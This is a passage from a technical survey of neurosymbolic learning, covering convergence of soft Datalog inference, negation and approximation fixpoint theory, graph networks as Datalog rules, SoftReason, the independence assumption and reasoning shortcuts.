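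For p above 0, the 2021 bounds grow exponentially with the number of atoms. *Optimal Convergence of Iterative Methods for Datalogo* (Frisk, Im and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with linear bounds. If n is the number of derived facts, (2p + 2)n steps are always enough, and (2p + 1)n are enough if no rule has more than one derived atom in its body, as in the path program. With 25 path facts and p = 1, the old bound is about 67 million steps and the new one is 75. Some programs need (p + 1)n − 1 steps, so the new bounds are at most about twice as large as necessary.

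A rule that joins two paths doubles the reachable length in each round, so it covers a chain of a hundred edges in eight rounds instead of the hundred needed when each round adds one edge. Frisk and colleagues point out that it is still no faster, because each round takes more computation.

### A maze that needs more rounds

Even when soft values settle in finitely many steps, they can need more steps than true and false values do. Li and colleagues show this with a maze of nine cells, A1 to C3, in which an agent must get from C1 to C3 without meeting an enemy. A network estimates how likely each cell is to contain an enemy, and Scallop uses max-min tags, so a route's value is that of its least safe cell.

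| Round | New route found | Value of path(C1,C3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | two moves, through C2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | none | 0.1 |
| 4 | four moves, through B2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | none | 0.2 |
| 6 | six moves, along the far side | 0.9 |
| 7 | none | 0.9 |

Two-valued forward chaining stops after four rounds, when it finds no new facts. With max-min tags, the best route appears only in round 6, and chaining stops after round 7, when no value in the database changes. The value of path(C1,C3) stays the same in rounds 3 and 5 while other values are still improving, so Scallop has to check the whole database. If it checked only this value, it would stop too early and return 0.1.

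Systems with a fixed number of rounds face a similar problem. Two-valued logic needs only enough rounds to reach the shallowest derivation of each fact, but soft values need enough to reach the best one, which may be much deeper. If NEUMANN or ∂ILP ran for four rounds on this maze, it would miss the safe route, whatever operators it used.

### Negation

The maze program contains the condition "not enemy", which Scallop computes as 1 − x, where x is the value of "enemy". In two-valued logic, a cell with a detected enemy would not count as safe. With soft values, a cell where "enemy" has the value 0.8 is safe to degree 0.2, so routes through it stay in the calculation and the network can still receive a gradient from them.

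Repeated inference may not converge when a fact depends on its own negation. Each application of the rule "p if not p" changes the value of p from x to 1 − x. Starting from 0, the value alternates between 0 and 1, and starting from 0.3, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. The only fixed point is 0.5, so the two-valued version of the program has none. Taking the maximum of the old and new values stops the oscillation, but it can preserve a conclusion that is no longer justified. Starting from 0, the first round sets p to 1 because p is absent, and later rounds keep it at 1 even though "not p" is now false.

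The same error can occur without a cycle. Take the rule "unreachable(e) if not path(a,e)" in the five-edge program. In the first round, path(a,e) is still 0, so unreachable(e) gets the value 1. Two rounds later the program derives path(a,e), but merging keeps unreachable(e) at 1, so the two facts contradict each other.

Stratification prevents both errors. It sorts the predicates into layers so that a rule uses negation only on predicates from lower layers. The system runs each layer to its fixed point before starting the next. Here it would derive all the path facts before evaluating "not path(a,e)". The rule "p if not p" cannot be stratified because p would have to be in a lower layer than itself. Scallop's compiler rejects such rules.

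Negation reverses the direction of errors from the lower layers, and stratification does not correct them. In the earlier example, path(a,e) has probability 0.48, so the correct value for "not path(a,e)" is 0.52. Multiplication with the maximum gives path(a,e) 0.40, so its negation gets 0.60. The probabilistic sum with "path then edge" gives 0.64, so the negation gets 0.36. Stopping the lower layer too early gives the negated fact too high a probability.

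### Lower and upper bounds

Some programs need cycles through negation, which stratification forbids. Adding a third truth value, "undefined", can give these programs a meaning. Abo Khamis and colleagues describe this approach, in which the negation of an undefined fact is also undefined. Each round can make an undefined fact true or false, but never the reverse. The operator is therefore monotone again, with respect to how much is known instead of how much is true.

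Approximation fixpoint theory, which Marc Denecker, Victor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński founded in 2000, generalises this idea. It replaces the value of each atom with a lower and an upper bound, starting from 0 and 1. It computes a new lower bound from the lower bounds of positive body atoms and 1 minus the upper bounds of negated ones. It computes a new upper bound from the upper bounds of positive body atoms and 1 minus the lower bounds of negated ones. More precise inputs never give less precise outputs, so a least precise fixed point always exists.

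Kettmann and colleagues applied the theory to fuzzy programs in 2025. One of their examples has four rules, with the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or":

- p if (not q) or r
- q if (not p) or s
- r if 0.3 or (s and 0.6)
- s if s

| Atom | Bounds from plain iteration | Well-founded bounds | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | any value from 0.3 to 1 |
| q | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 | 1 minus the value of p |
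| r | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| s | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Plain iteration cannot narrow the bounds on s, because any value satisfies the rule "s if s". The well-founded semantics requires support from outside the cycle. To compute each bound, it fixes the negated atoms at their current values and runs ordinary forward chaining from 0. s then stays at 0, so r settles at 0.3. The upper bound of q falls to 0.7, because p is at least 0.3.

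A stable model is a single valuation that forward chaining reproduces when it starts from 0 and holds the negated atoms at their values in that valuation. This program has infinitely many stable models, one for each value of p from 0.3 to 1. The rule "p if not p" has exactly one, with p at 0.5, though its well-founded bounds remain 0 and 1. Kettmann and colleagues prove that the well-founded bounds enclose every stable model.

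They also describe tighter bounds, called the ultimate semantics. If x is the current value of p, the rules "p if p" and "p if not p" together give p the value max(x, 1 − x), which is always at least 0.5. The standard method evaluates the two occurrences of p separately and returns bounds of 0 to 1, while the ultimate method considers all values of x between the current bounds and returns 0.5 to 1. If p were a statement with an unknown probability, the probability of "p or not p" would be 1, so the fuzzy bounds can't replace a probability calculation here.

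The theory specifies what values a program with negation should have, but it does not yet provide a training method. The well-founded bounds, like Praline's intervals, do not provide a single prediction for a loss function, and the stable semantics may return infinitely many valuations. Kettmann and colleagues also leave open how many steps the iteration takes. They expect an infinite sequence of ordinary steps to be enough for finite programs with rational values, but have not proved it.

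*Paraconsistent Semantics for Extended Fuzzy Logic Programs via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (Kettmann, Strass and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to two kinds of negation. Negation by failure holds when there is no evidence for a fact, and strong negation when there is evidence against it. An aerial photograph of ground hidden by cloud provides no evidence for a road, whereas a clear view of a river without a bridge provides evidence against a road across it. A single soft value of 0 cannot distinguish these cases.

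The extended semantics gives each atom one value for truth and another for falsity. The atom for a road hidden by cloud would have 0 for both. With the usual negation, 1 − x, the values are contradictory if they sum to more than 1, for example 0.7 for truth and 0.6 for falsity. Under this semantics, such a contradiction does not make every other statement derivable. The semantics also allows Gödel's negation, which turns 0 into 1 and everything else into 0. That function would be a poor choice for training, because its derivative is zero wherever it is defined.

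Another approach records how many negations a conclusion depends on. *Every Formula-Based Logic Program Has a Least Infinite-Valued Model* (Lüdecke, 2011) builds on a scale of truth values by Panos Rondogiannis and William Wadge. The scale runs from completely false through ever weaker falsity to a middle value, "undefined", and then through ever stronger truth to completely true. Each negation swaps truth and falsity and moves the result one level towards the middle. In Lüdecke's example, Bugs Bunny is grey, and Roger Rabbit is white if he is not grey. Nothing shows that Roger is grey, so "Roger is white" is true, but one level weaker than "Bugs is grey". The rule "p if not p" gives p the middle value, the only one that negation leaves unchanged. The levels are ranks, not probabilities, and they ensure that every program has a least model.

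*Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) describes a theorem prover for uncertain knowledge that instead handles each type of cycle separately. A rule of the form "p unless p" contributes nothing, so p remains unknown if it has no other support. When p holds unless q does, and q holds unless p does, the prover returns full confidence in whichever of the two it is asked about, using the same knowledge base. Combining the two answers would mean believing both facts, although each rule applies only if the other's conclusion fails.

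## Graph networks that learn the consequence operator

Unlike NEUMANN, a graph neural network learns its messages without being given any rules. Under certain conditions, the trained network computes T_P for some Datalog program, and one can in principle recover that program from its weights.

### One layer, and how facts enter it

A graph neural network attaches a vector of numbers, its features, to each node. A layer replaces the vector v of every node by

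new v = σ( A v + sum over link types c of B_c × agg(vectors of the nodes that v has a c-link to) + b )

The matrix A weights the node's own features, and each matrix B_c weights the features that arrive along links of type c. The function agg combines any number of neighbours into one vector, for example by taking the sum, mean or maximum of each entry. The vector b is a constant offset, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. All nodes share the same matrices, so a network trained on one graph can run on another. After the last layer, a threshold turns each feature into true or false.

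The canonical encoding turns a set of facts into such a graph. Each constant becomes a node. A unary fact such as open(a) sets one feature of node a to 1, and a binary fact such as edge(a,b) becomes a link from a to b. The network's layers change features but not links, so it can derive new unary facts but not new binary ones. For example, it can derive reach(a), meaning that one can get from a to e, but not path(a,e).

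A single layer is enough for the rule "reach(X) if open(X) and edge(X,Y) and reach(Y)". It computes

new reach(X) = ReLU( 2 × reach(X) + open(X) + max of reach(Y) over all links from X to Y − 1 )

and counts the result as true if it is at least 1. The first term preserves facts that are already true. Suppose that in the five-edge graph every point except d is open, and the only reach fact at the start is reach(e).

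| Point | 2 × reach | open | Best neighbour | Result after subtracting 1 | reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | false |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | false |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | false |
| e | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | true |

The formula without its first term is the Łukasiewicz t-norm, so a network with these weights would also have a zero gradient for low values.

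### One application equals one round of Datalog

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, prove that such a translation exists for every network that meets three conditions. The matrices A and B_c must contain no negative numbers, although b may. Each layer must aggregate by sum, by maximum, or by adding up the k largest values. The function σ must never decrease, never be negative and have no upper limit, which allows ReLU but rules out the sigmoid. When applied to any dataset for one round, the corresponding Datalog program derives exactly the same facts as the network.

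This is surprising for sums, because a node can have any number of neighbours, while a rule has a fixed number of variables. The proof relies on three properties of these networks.

- **Distance.** With L layers, a node's result depends only on constants at most L links away. A rule body shaped like a tree of depth L can describe everything relevant.
- **Counting.** Non-negative weights leave a smallest amount above zero that a neighbour can contribute. If the threshold is 1 and each neighbour adds at least 0.3, four contributing neighbours are always enough, and a fifth changes nothing. A rule can express this with four variables that must stand for different constants.
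- **Monotonicity.** Adding facts never lowers a feature. If the network derives a fact from some part of a dataset, it also derives the corresponding fact wherever the same pattern occurs.

The program consists of all tree-shaped rules, up to a certain size, that are sound for the network. A rule is sound if the network derives everything that the rule derives, on every dataset. Monotonicity makes it enough to test the network on the rule's body alone. For the reach rule, the test uses the facts open(x), edge(x,y) and reach(y), once with different constants for x and y and once with the same constant for both. If the network derives reach(x) both times, the rule is sound.

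Networks that use only the maximum cannot count, so their rules never need to require that different variables stand for different constants. Conversely, every program of tree-shaped rules without such requirements has an equivalent network of this kind. The construction gives each possible tree-shaped body its own feature, so the network can be very large. For two unary predicates, one type of link, and trees of depth 2 with a size parameter of 2, Tena Cucala and colleagues give an upper bound of about 281 trillion features on the widest layer. They present the translation as possible in principle and leave a practical method to later work.

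### Why one application cannot express reachability

The table shows that one application of the layer gets only from e back to c. A second application would add reach(b) and a third reach(a). More layers extend the range, but no fixed number is always enough. In a chain of L + 1 edges where all points are open, a network with L layers gives the first point the same value whether or not the last one is marked with reach, although the correct answers differ. Feeding the output back into the layer solves the problem, because each application performs another round of the same program, and enough rounds lead to its least fixed point.

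Tree-shaped bodies also exclude cycles. The rule "corner(X) if edge(X,Y) and edge(Y,Z) and edge(Z,X)" picks out points on a triangle. A monotonic network with the canonical encoding cannot implement this rule, because within a limited number of steps, a triangle viewed from any of its points looks the same as a long chain.

Changing the encoding allows the network to derive binary facts. An earlier scheme by Tena Cucala and colleagues adds a node for each pair of constants that occur together in some binary fact. In the five-edge graph, the pair a and b gets a node but the pair a and e does not, so the network still cannot derive four of the nine path facts. Adding nodes for all pairs removes this limit, but the number of nodes then grows quadratically with the number of constants.

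Another option is to let the network compute a vector for each constant and then apply a scoring function to every pair of vectors. A high score means that the link exists. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, show what this costs for networks with maximum aggregation and a scoring function that never falls when its inputs rise. A rule that joins two links is sound only if a looser, tree-shaped rule is sound as well. For the path program, the looser rule could be

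path(X,Y) if edge(X,Z₁) and path(Z₂,Y)

Here Z₁ and Z₂ no longer have to be the same point. If one island has a road from a to b and another has a road from c to d, this rule derives a path from a to d even though the sea separates the islands. The network computes the vector for a without using d, so the score can only reflect that a has a road out and d has a road in.

### Do trained networks learn sound rules?

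Ordinary training can produce negative weights, which let an additional fact lower a feature and remove a conclusion. Suppose a node gets a value of 3 when a rule's body holds, the threshold is 1, and each neighbour of some irrelevant kind subtracts 0.01. With 201 such neighbours, the value falls to 0.99 and the network no longer derives the fact, although the body still holds. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) calls an output feature unbounded if extra facts can push it down without limit, and proves that no Datalog rule for such a feature is sound.

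They then trained R-GCN, a standard graph network for knowledge graphs, on the LogInfer benchmark. LogInfer takes an existing knowledge graph and adds the consequences of chosen rules, such as a rule that one relation always implies another. On six datasets with only monotonic rules, R-GCN reached accuracies between 92.2% and 99.7%. But every output feature was unbounded in every run, so the networks had no sound rules.

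With negative weights set to 0 after each training step, between 52% and 100% of the added rules were now sound, and accuracy was higher than R-GCN's on five of the six datasets. The restriction does harm when the data contain exceptions. In another dataset, some relations follow from ordinary rules, but others follow from rules with a negated condition, which a monotonic network cannot represent. As a compromise, Morris and colleagues also tried setting small weights to 0 until more than a chosen share of the output features behaved monotonically.

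| Training on the mixed dataset | Accuracy | Added monotonic rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of features monotonic | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All weights non-negative | 66.9% | 52% |

Soundness is a strict standard because it covers every possible dataset. Proving a rule unsound may require a node with thousands of unusual neighbours, and the experiments did not measure how many are needed. An accurate network without sound rules may therefore still follow the intended rules on every graph it is used on. But its accuracy does not guarantee that it will follow them on graphs structured differently from the test data.

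A network can also have many sound rules without having learned well. In their 2025 experiments with scoring functions, Morris and colleagues found that about 970 of 980 possible rules with a single body atom were sound for one monotonic model. The rules were sound because the model predicted almost everything, and its accuracy was 53%.

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that averaging breaks monotonicity even if all weights are non-negative. If one neighbour of X has the feature reach and m − 1 others do not, the mean is 1/m, which approaches 0 as m grows. For the rule "reach(X) if edge(X,Y) and reach(Y)" to be sound, the network must still derive reach(X) however small the mean is. In the limit, it must derive reach(X) for any point with an outgoing edge, even if none of its neighbours has the feature. More generally,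 any sound rule in the broad monotonic class the paper studies reduces to rules that check only X's own features and whether X has any links of certain types.

Their experiments with non-negative weights confirm how restrictive this is. On one LogInfer dataset generated by symmetry rules, which reverse a relation between x and y, the averaging networks reached 100% accuracy but had only 0.4 sound rules on average. In the 2024 experiments, all the symmetry rules added to this dataset were sound for networks that used sums and non-negative weights.

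Some of the sound rules were absurd. On a dataset about universities, Morris and Horrocks found a network for which the rule "everything is a publication" was sound. Publications there have no incoming links, so the network had learned "publication" as the default class and used incoming links only as evidence for other classes. This was apparent from the extracted rule but not from the network's accuracy.

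### Graph networks written as rules

A neural network can also be built from the rules. *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2015) describes how to unfold one from weighted rules with variables, so that all ground instances of a rule share its weights. Sourek, Zelezny and Kuzelka (2020), in *Beyond Graph Neural Networks with Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, use such rules to write existing graph networks as short logic programs. Their software is called NeuraLogic.

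A graph network layer then takes a single rule, "node2(X) if node1(Y) and edge(Y,X)". The documentation of PyNeuraLogic, the Python version, adds weights to it:

- a 10 × 20 matrix on node1(Y), which turns each neighbour's 20 features into 10 before aggregation
- a 5 × 10 matrix on node2(X), which turns the aggregated 10 features into 5

The layer has 250 weights regardless of the size of the graph. With five constants, the rule has 25 ground instances. In the five-edge graph, the edge fact holds in five of these instances, and each of the five sends one message. Ordinary logical inference determines which messages are sent, and the weights determine their contents.

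The numbers attached to node2(b) are therefore learned features, which need not lie between 0 and 1 or measure how true the fact is. This is the main difference from ∂ILP and NEUMANN, which attach a soft value to each atom. A NeuraLogic program can still use the full range of rule bodies. For example, a rule with the body "edge(X,Y) and edge(Y,Z) and edge(Z,X)" sends messages only around triangles, which the layers described above cannot detect. However, the user has to know that triangles matter, because training adjusts the weights but not the rules.

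### SoftReason's learned operator

SoftReason, AbdAlmageed's system for answering questions about people in photographs, learns the rules as well and keeps a soft value for every possible binary fact. Its state is a three-dimensional table, the fact tensor, whose entry F[u,p,v] is the soft value of the statement that relation p holds between entities u and v. With 20 candidate entities and 100 relations from the knowledge base Wikidata, the tensor has 20 × 100 × 20 = 40,000 entries. Every pair of entities has its own entries, so SoftReason can derive a link between any two entities. It also checks each possible intermediate entity separately, which avoids the looser rule that scoring functions require.

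A frozen image network supplies features of the photograph, which trained layers distribute over the candidate entities. A scoring function then fills in the initial tensor. Each reasoning step has four parts:

1. **Mixing body predicates.** SoftReason has eight channels, each a soft version of a rule with two body atoms. For each atom, a channel has a softmax distribution over the 100 relations. If it gives 0.8 to born_in and 0.2 to lives_in, and these have the values 0.9 and 0.4 for a pair of entities, the mixture has the value 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8.
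2. **Combining witnesses.** The channel multiplies the first mixture for (u,z) by the second for (z,v), and combines the products over all witnesses z.
3. **Choosing a head.** For each relation, SoftReason averages the channels with learned weights and multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1. The weights and the gate depend on the question.
4. **Merging.** The probabilistic sum adds the proposals to the old tensor.

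Mixing relations inside a rule takes far fewer weights than ∂ILP's method of weighting complete rules. Two distributions over 100 relations cover all 10,000 ordered pairs. But a channel that hasn't settled on one rule also mixes in unintended ones. If its weights are split evenly between "born_in, then located_in" and "works_for, then based_in", it gives a quarter of the weight to each of four combinations, including "born_in, then based_in". Each channel is also a chain of exactly two body atoms, so SoftReason could represent the one-atom rule "path(X,Y) if edge(X,Y)" only with the help of a relation that links each entity to itself.

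Because the gate depends on the question, the same facts can lead to different conclusions for different questions, whereas T_P depends only on the facts.

### Does SoftReason contain classical rule chaining?

AbdAlmageed writes that the operator recovers a classical rule when the distributions over relations and channels each put all their probability on one choice. That holds for the choice of relations, but the gate and the witness formula remain. The formula is the probabilistic sum with an exponent of 1/m, where m is the number of candidate entities, so it averages the logarithms that the probabilistic sum adds. With one witness at 0.9 and nine at 0, the result is 1 − 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.21, even though ordinary chaining would need only that one witness.

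| Value of the only witness | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The claim holds in the idealised case where a product is exactly 1 and the gate is fully open, because the result is then 1 for any number of candidates. SoftReason's products never reach 1, because its facts come from a sigmoid, which stays below 1, and the program caps every product slightly below 1 to keep the logarithm finite. With a cap of 0.999999, even a certain witness among 20 candidates would give only 0.50.

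Like averaging networks, the formula also has the weakness that adding an irrelevant entity to the list of candidates lowers the value of every conclusion. SoftReason is therefore monotone only while the list stays the same, whereas adding a constant never removes a conclusion from T_P.

The loss grows with the length of a derivation. If a second step combines the 0.21 with another fact at 0.9, again with ten candidates and one witness, the new conclusion gets about 0.02. Merging raises the value instead, and three steps that each propose 0.21 for the same fact bring it to 0.50. The final values therefore depend on the number of candidates and steps as well as on the evidence, although they can still rank the answers correctly.

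### The experiment on visual questions

AbdAlmageed tested SoftReason on KVQA, a set of questions about photographs of named people. Answering them requires following one or more Wikidata relations, for example from a person to a birthplace and from there to a country. SoftReason ran three reasoning steps per question. During training, it received known Wikidata facts both as additional evidence in the initial tensor and as labels for the facts it extracted from the image. A third loss term penalised any change that a further reasoning step would make, to push the operator towards a fixed point. At test time, AbdAlmageed switched off the Wikidata evidence, so the initial facts came from the photograph alone.

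| Questions | Correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| One relation | 93.2% |
| Two relations | 98.2% |
| All | 94.3% |

The correct answer was among the top five of 20 candidates in 99.4% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. No test question needed three relations and, judging by the percentages, only about a fifth needed two.

The higher score on two-relation questions does not establish that the learned operator contributes to multi-step reasoning, although AbdAlmageed regards it as evidence of this. A two-relation question requires one more step than a one-relation question, so a higher score suggests that these questions were easier for some other reason, such as having fewer plausible candidate answers. The scoring function could also have learned to score the final link highly without any chaining. A run with the reasoning steps switched off would separate these explanations,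 but the paper reports none.

The large lead over earlier systems is also hard to interpret. AbdAlmageed took the earlier systems' scores from the published papers and did not rerun those systems with the same 20 candidates. The choice of candidates matters because a list drawn from the Wikidata entries around the right person would already reveal much about who is in the picture.

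## Training a network from derived facts alone

SoftReason's training data included labels for the facts in each photograph as well as the answers to the questions. Labelling such facts takes a lot of human work, so most neurosymbolic systems rely on the gradient from labelled conclusions alone. How well this works depends on how much a conclusion narrows down the facts that could have led to it.

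### One label for two hidden facts

Suppose a network gives two facts, A and B, the probabilities p and q, and the label is that exactly one of them is true. One rule derives this conclusion from "A and not B", another from "B and not A". The two bodies exclude each other, so if A and B are independent, the conclusion has the probability

S = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The usual loss is −log S. Its derivative is −(1 − 2q)/S with respect to p and −(1 − 2p)/S with respect to q. At p = q = 0.5, S is 0.5 and both derivatives are 0, so gradient descent does not move. This point is a saddle, and a small change to p or q is enough for training to move away from it. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the derivative with respect to q is 0.4, so q falls. Once q is below 0.5, p rises, and training ends near p = 1 and q = 0. Starting from p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, it ends near p = 0 and q = 1.

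S reaches 1 only at these two corners. The label doesn't favor either corner, so a cautious answer would give "only A" and "only B" a probability of 0.5 each. Two independent outputs cannot represent this, because giving each fact a probability of 0.5 gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two that contradict the label. A network that has settled in one corner also has difficulty reaching the other, because every path between them crosses the line p = q, where S = 2p(1 − p) is at most 0.5.

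### The case against independence

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together, and proves that the example is typical. If the network gives the lamps independent probabilities r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg, which is 1 only if r or g is 0. Starting from r = 0.9 and g = 0.6, gradient descent lowers g faster than r, and training can end with g near 0 and r still high. The network then assigns almost no probability to green being on, although the rule does not favour either lamp.

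An implicant is a choice of values for some of the facts that guarantees the rule holds, whatever values the other facts take. "Red is off" is an implicant for the traffic light, and so is "green is off". Their central theorem is that independent outputs satisfy a rule with certainty if and only if the outputs fixed at 0 or 1 form an implicant. For "exactly one of A and B", no single value is enough, so both outputs must be certain.

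Two more theorems concern optimisation. The first shows that the loss is convex, which rules out disconnected minima, only if a single implicant covers every permitted combination. The label then fixes some facts and gives no information about the rest. The second gives the condition for the best solutions to form one connected region. The traffic light meets this condition because one can move from "red is off" to "green is off" through "both are off". Sums of handwritten digits do not meet it. If the label is 9, the ten pairs from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0 are isolated solutions, and the number of such solutions grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

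These theorems describe the space of output probabilities, not the network's weights, so they do not show how often training fails in practice. In Takemura and Inoue's comparison, DeepProbLog, DeepStochLog and NeurASP learned to read digits well from two-digit sums, even though all three assume independence.

Dropping independence does not automatically produce cautious answers either. A model with one output for each combination of facts can represent any split of probability among them, and its loss is convex in those probabilities, but in a simulation of the traffic light it also ended up close to the certain answers. Adding a term that rewards an even spread of probability counteracted this drift. With independent outputs, the same term only made the solution violate the rule, leaving a probability of 0.023 that both lamps were on.

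One fuzzy operator, the bounded sum, avoids the bias. Used as "or", it gives "red is off or green is off" the truth value min(1, 2 − r − g), which is 1 whenever r + g is at most 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0.5, but its formula gives 1.) This value is the upper Fréchet bound, so it reaches 1 if some dependence between the lamps could satisfy the rule. The gradient is then zero, so the rule no longer influences training.

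### The reply about negative examples

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) objects that the 2024 analysis uses a non-standard loss, which covers only examples that satisfy the rule. DeepProbLog's loss also covers negative examples, for which it is −log(1 − S). Without negative examples, a network can reach zero loss on the traffic light by answering "both lamps are off" for every image.

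They tested their objection with handwritten digits, where a 1 stood for a lamp that was on and a 0 for one that was off. Each of the 3,200 training examples was a pair of images, labelled only by whether the pair satisfied the rule. Two networks, one for each lamp, provided independent probabilities. When the training data included negative examples, the networks learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. Without negative examples, they classified every test pair as "both off", including pairs of 1s.

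Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also trained a single network with a softmax over the four combinations, which does not assume independence. The network recognised pairs of 1s, but for all other images it gave most of the probability to the same permitted combination. Zsolt Zombori and colleagues had predicted this winner-take-all effect. If two permitted combinations have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 and the rest are forbidden, the gradient step raises the softmax input of the first by 0.27 times the learning rate and that of the second by 0.13 times the learning rate, which widens the gap between them. Zombori and colleagues proved the effect for a network with one linear layer and observed it in deeper networks.

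The experiments show that independent outputs can learn the right facts and that, on this task, they do so better than a softmax over combinations. This does not refute the 2024 theorem about implicants, because the loss for an individual positive example has the same minima in both versions. Negative examples help because the network uses the same weights for all images, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. Whether negative examples provide enough information depends on the rule.

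### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can give correct conclusions and still misidentify the facts behind them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025). In their smallest example, the training set contains only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that classifies 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right.

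More formally, a shortcut maps every combination of input facts in the data to one from which the rules derive the same label, changing at least one combination. Shortcuts therefore do not increase the training loss, and more data of the same kind does not rule them out.

An early example comes from the 2017 ∂ILP experiments in which Evans and Grefenstette trained the last layer of the digit classifier together with the rules. When the task was to recognise whether one number precedes another, the network classified the image of n as 9 − n, so 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. This reversed the order of the digits, so the predecessor relation on the images became the successor relation on the symbols, which ∂ILP already had as background knowledge. Its answers were correct, but almost every rule about particular digits would have failed with this numbering.

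In another task, recognising whether two images show the same number, the network could swap 1 and 2, because any consistent numbering works. When it only had to recognise zero, it identified 0 reliably and spread the other digits over many symbols. Evans and Grefenstette thought these results illustrated how arbitrary symbols are. The reversed digits also show why learning rules and perception together allows additional shortcuts. If the predecessor rule had been fixed in advance, the reversed numbering would have produced wrong answers.

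Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that represents pedestrians as red lights still makes the right decision every time. If engineers later reuse it in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, it can drive into people. The shortcut also makes the system's explanations wrong, since it would report a red light where there is only a pedestrian.

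A rule can even have a trivial shortcut. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* gives the example of three images of digits, where the only rule is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies this rule.

### The answer about swapped digits

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the traffic light was a convenient test for independence because it has no shortcuts. Only one combination violates its rule, so a negative label directly identifies two 1s. Once the network recognises 1s, a permitted pair that contains a 1 reveals what a 0 looks like.

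Knowing whether exactly one of two binary digits is a 1 does not determine either digit. A positive label allows (0,1) and (1,0), and a negative one allows (0,0) and (1,1), so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still fits all the labels. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network with independent outputs on this task 20 times, using both positive and negative examples. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

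They argue that a model should recognise such ambiguity. Given images of a 0 and a 1, it should assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the readings (0,1) and (1,0). Their theorems give the conditions under which independent outputs can do this. For each true combination of facts, they collect all the combinations it could turn into under the possible readings of the data, including the correct one. Independent outputs can represent every weighting of these readings if and only if each collection contains a single combination, or two that differ in exactly one fact. Since (0,1) and (1,0) differ in two facts, independent outputs cannot represent every weighting of them.

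The network can represent even one weighting that gives every reading some probability only if each collection of readings results from fixing some facts and leaving all others free. This holds, for example, if the label is the first digit regardless of the second, but few practical tasks are like that. A larger network would not help, because the proofs already allow the network to be any function of the image.

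Van Krieken and colleagues then compared three kinds of model on both tasks. The joint model has one output for each combination. The autoregressive model predicts the first digit, then uses it to predict the second. They trained each model with the standard loss and with a "uniform" loss, which favours equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

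| Model and loss | Traffic light: digits correct | Traffic light: calibration error | Exactly one: digits correct | Exactly one: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Joint, standard | 69.3% | 29.7 | 53.6% | 45.0 |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, standard | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

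All five predicted the labels with an accuracy above 99.7% on both tasks. On the ambiguous task, no method can recognise more than about half the digits on average, because the labels do not determine which reading is right. Calibration error is the useful difference, falling from 55 to 6.6 or 10.2 for models that use the uniform loss and do not treat their outputs as independent. Models with independent outputs and the uniform loss did not learn the labels, reaching only 51% accuracy on the ambiguous task.

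Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive model can solve the traffic light task and recognise the ambiguity in the other task. But it needs a different loss for each. The joint model with the uniform loss is well calibrated on both, but it scores 75.7% on the traffic light, about the same as labelling both lamps off in every permitted image. A user who does not know whether a task has shortcuts would not know which model and loss to choose.

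The table also shows that independence does not cause the shortcut, since with the standard loss the autoregressive model did just as badly on the ambiguous task as the independent one. But the theorems prove that no independent network can represent the ambiguity accurately, with or without negative examples. The experiments by Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires show that this limitation is harmless if the labels determine the facts, because the right answer is then certain.

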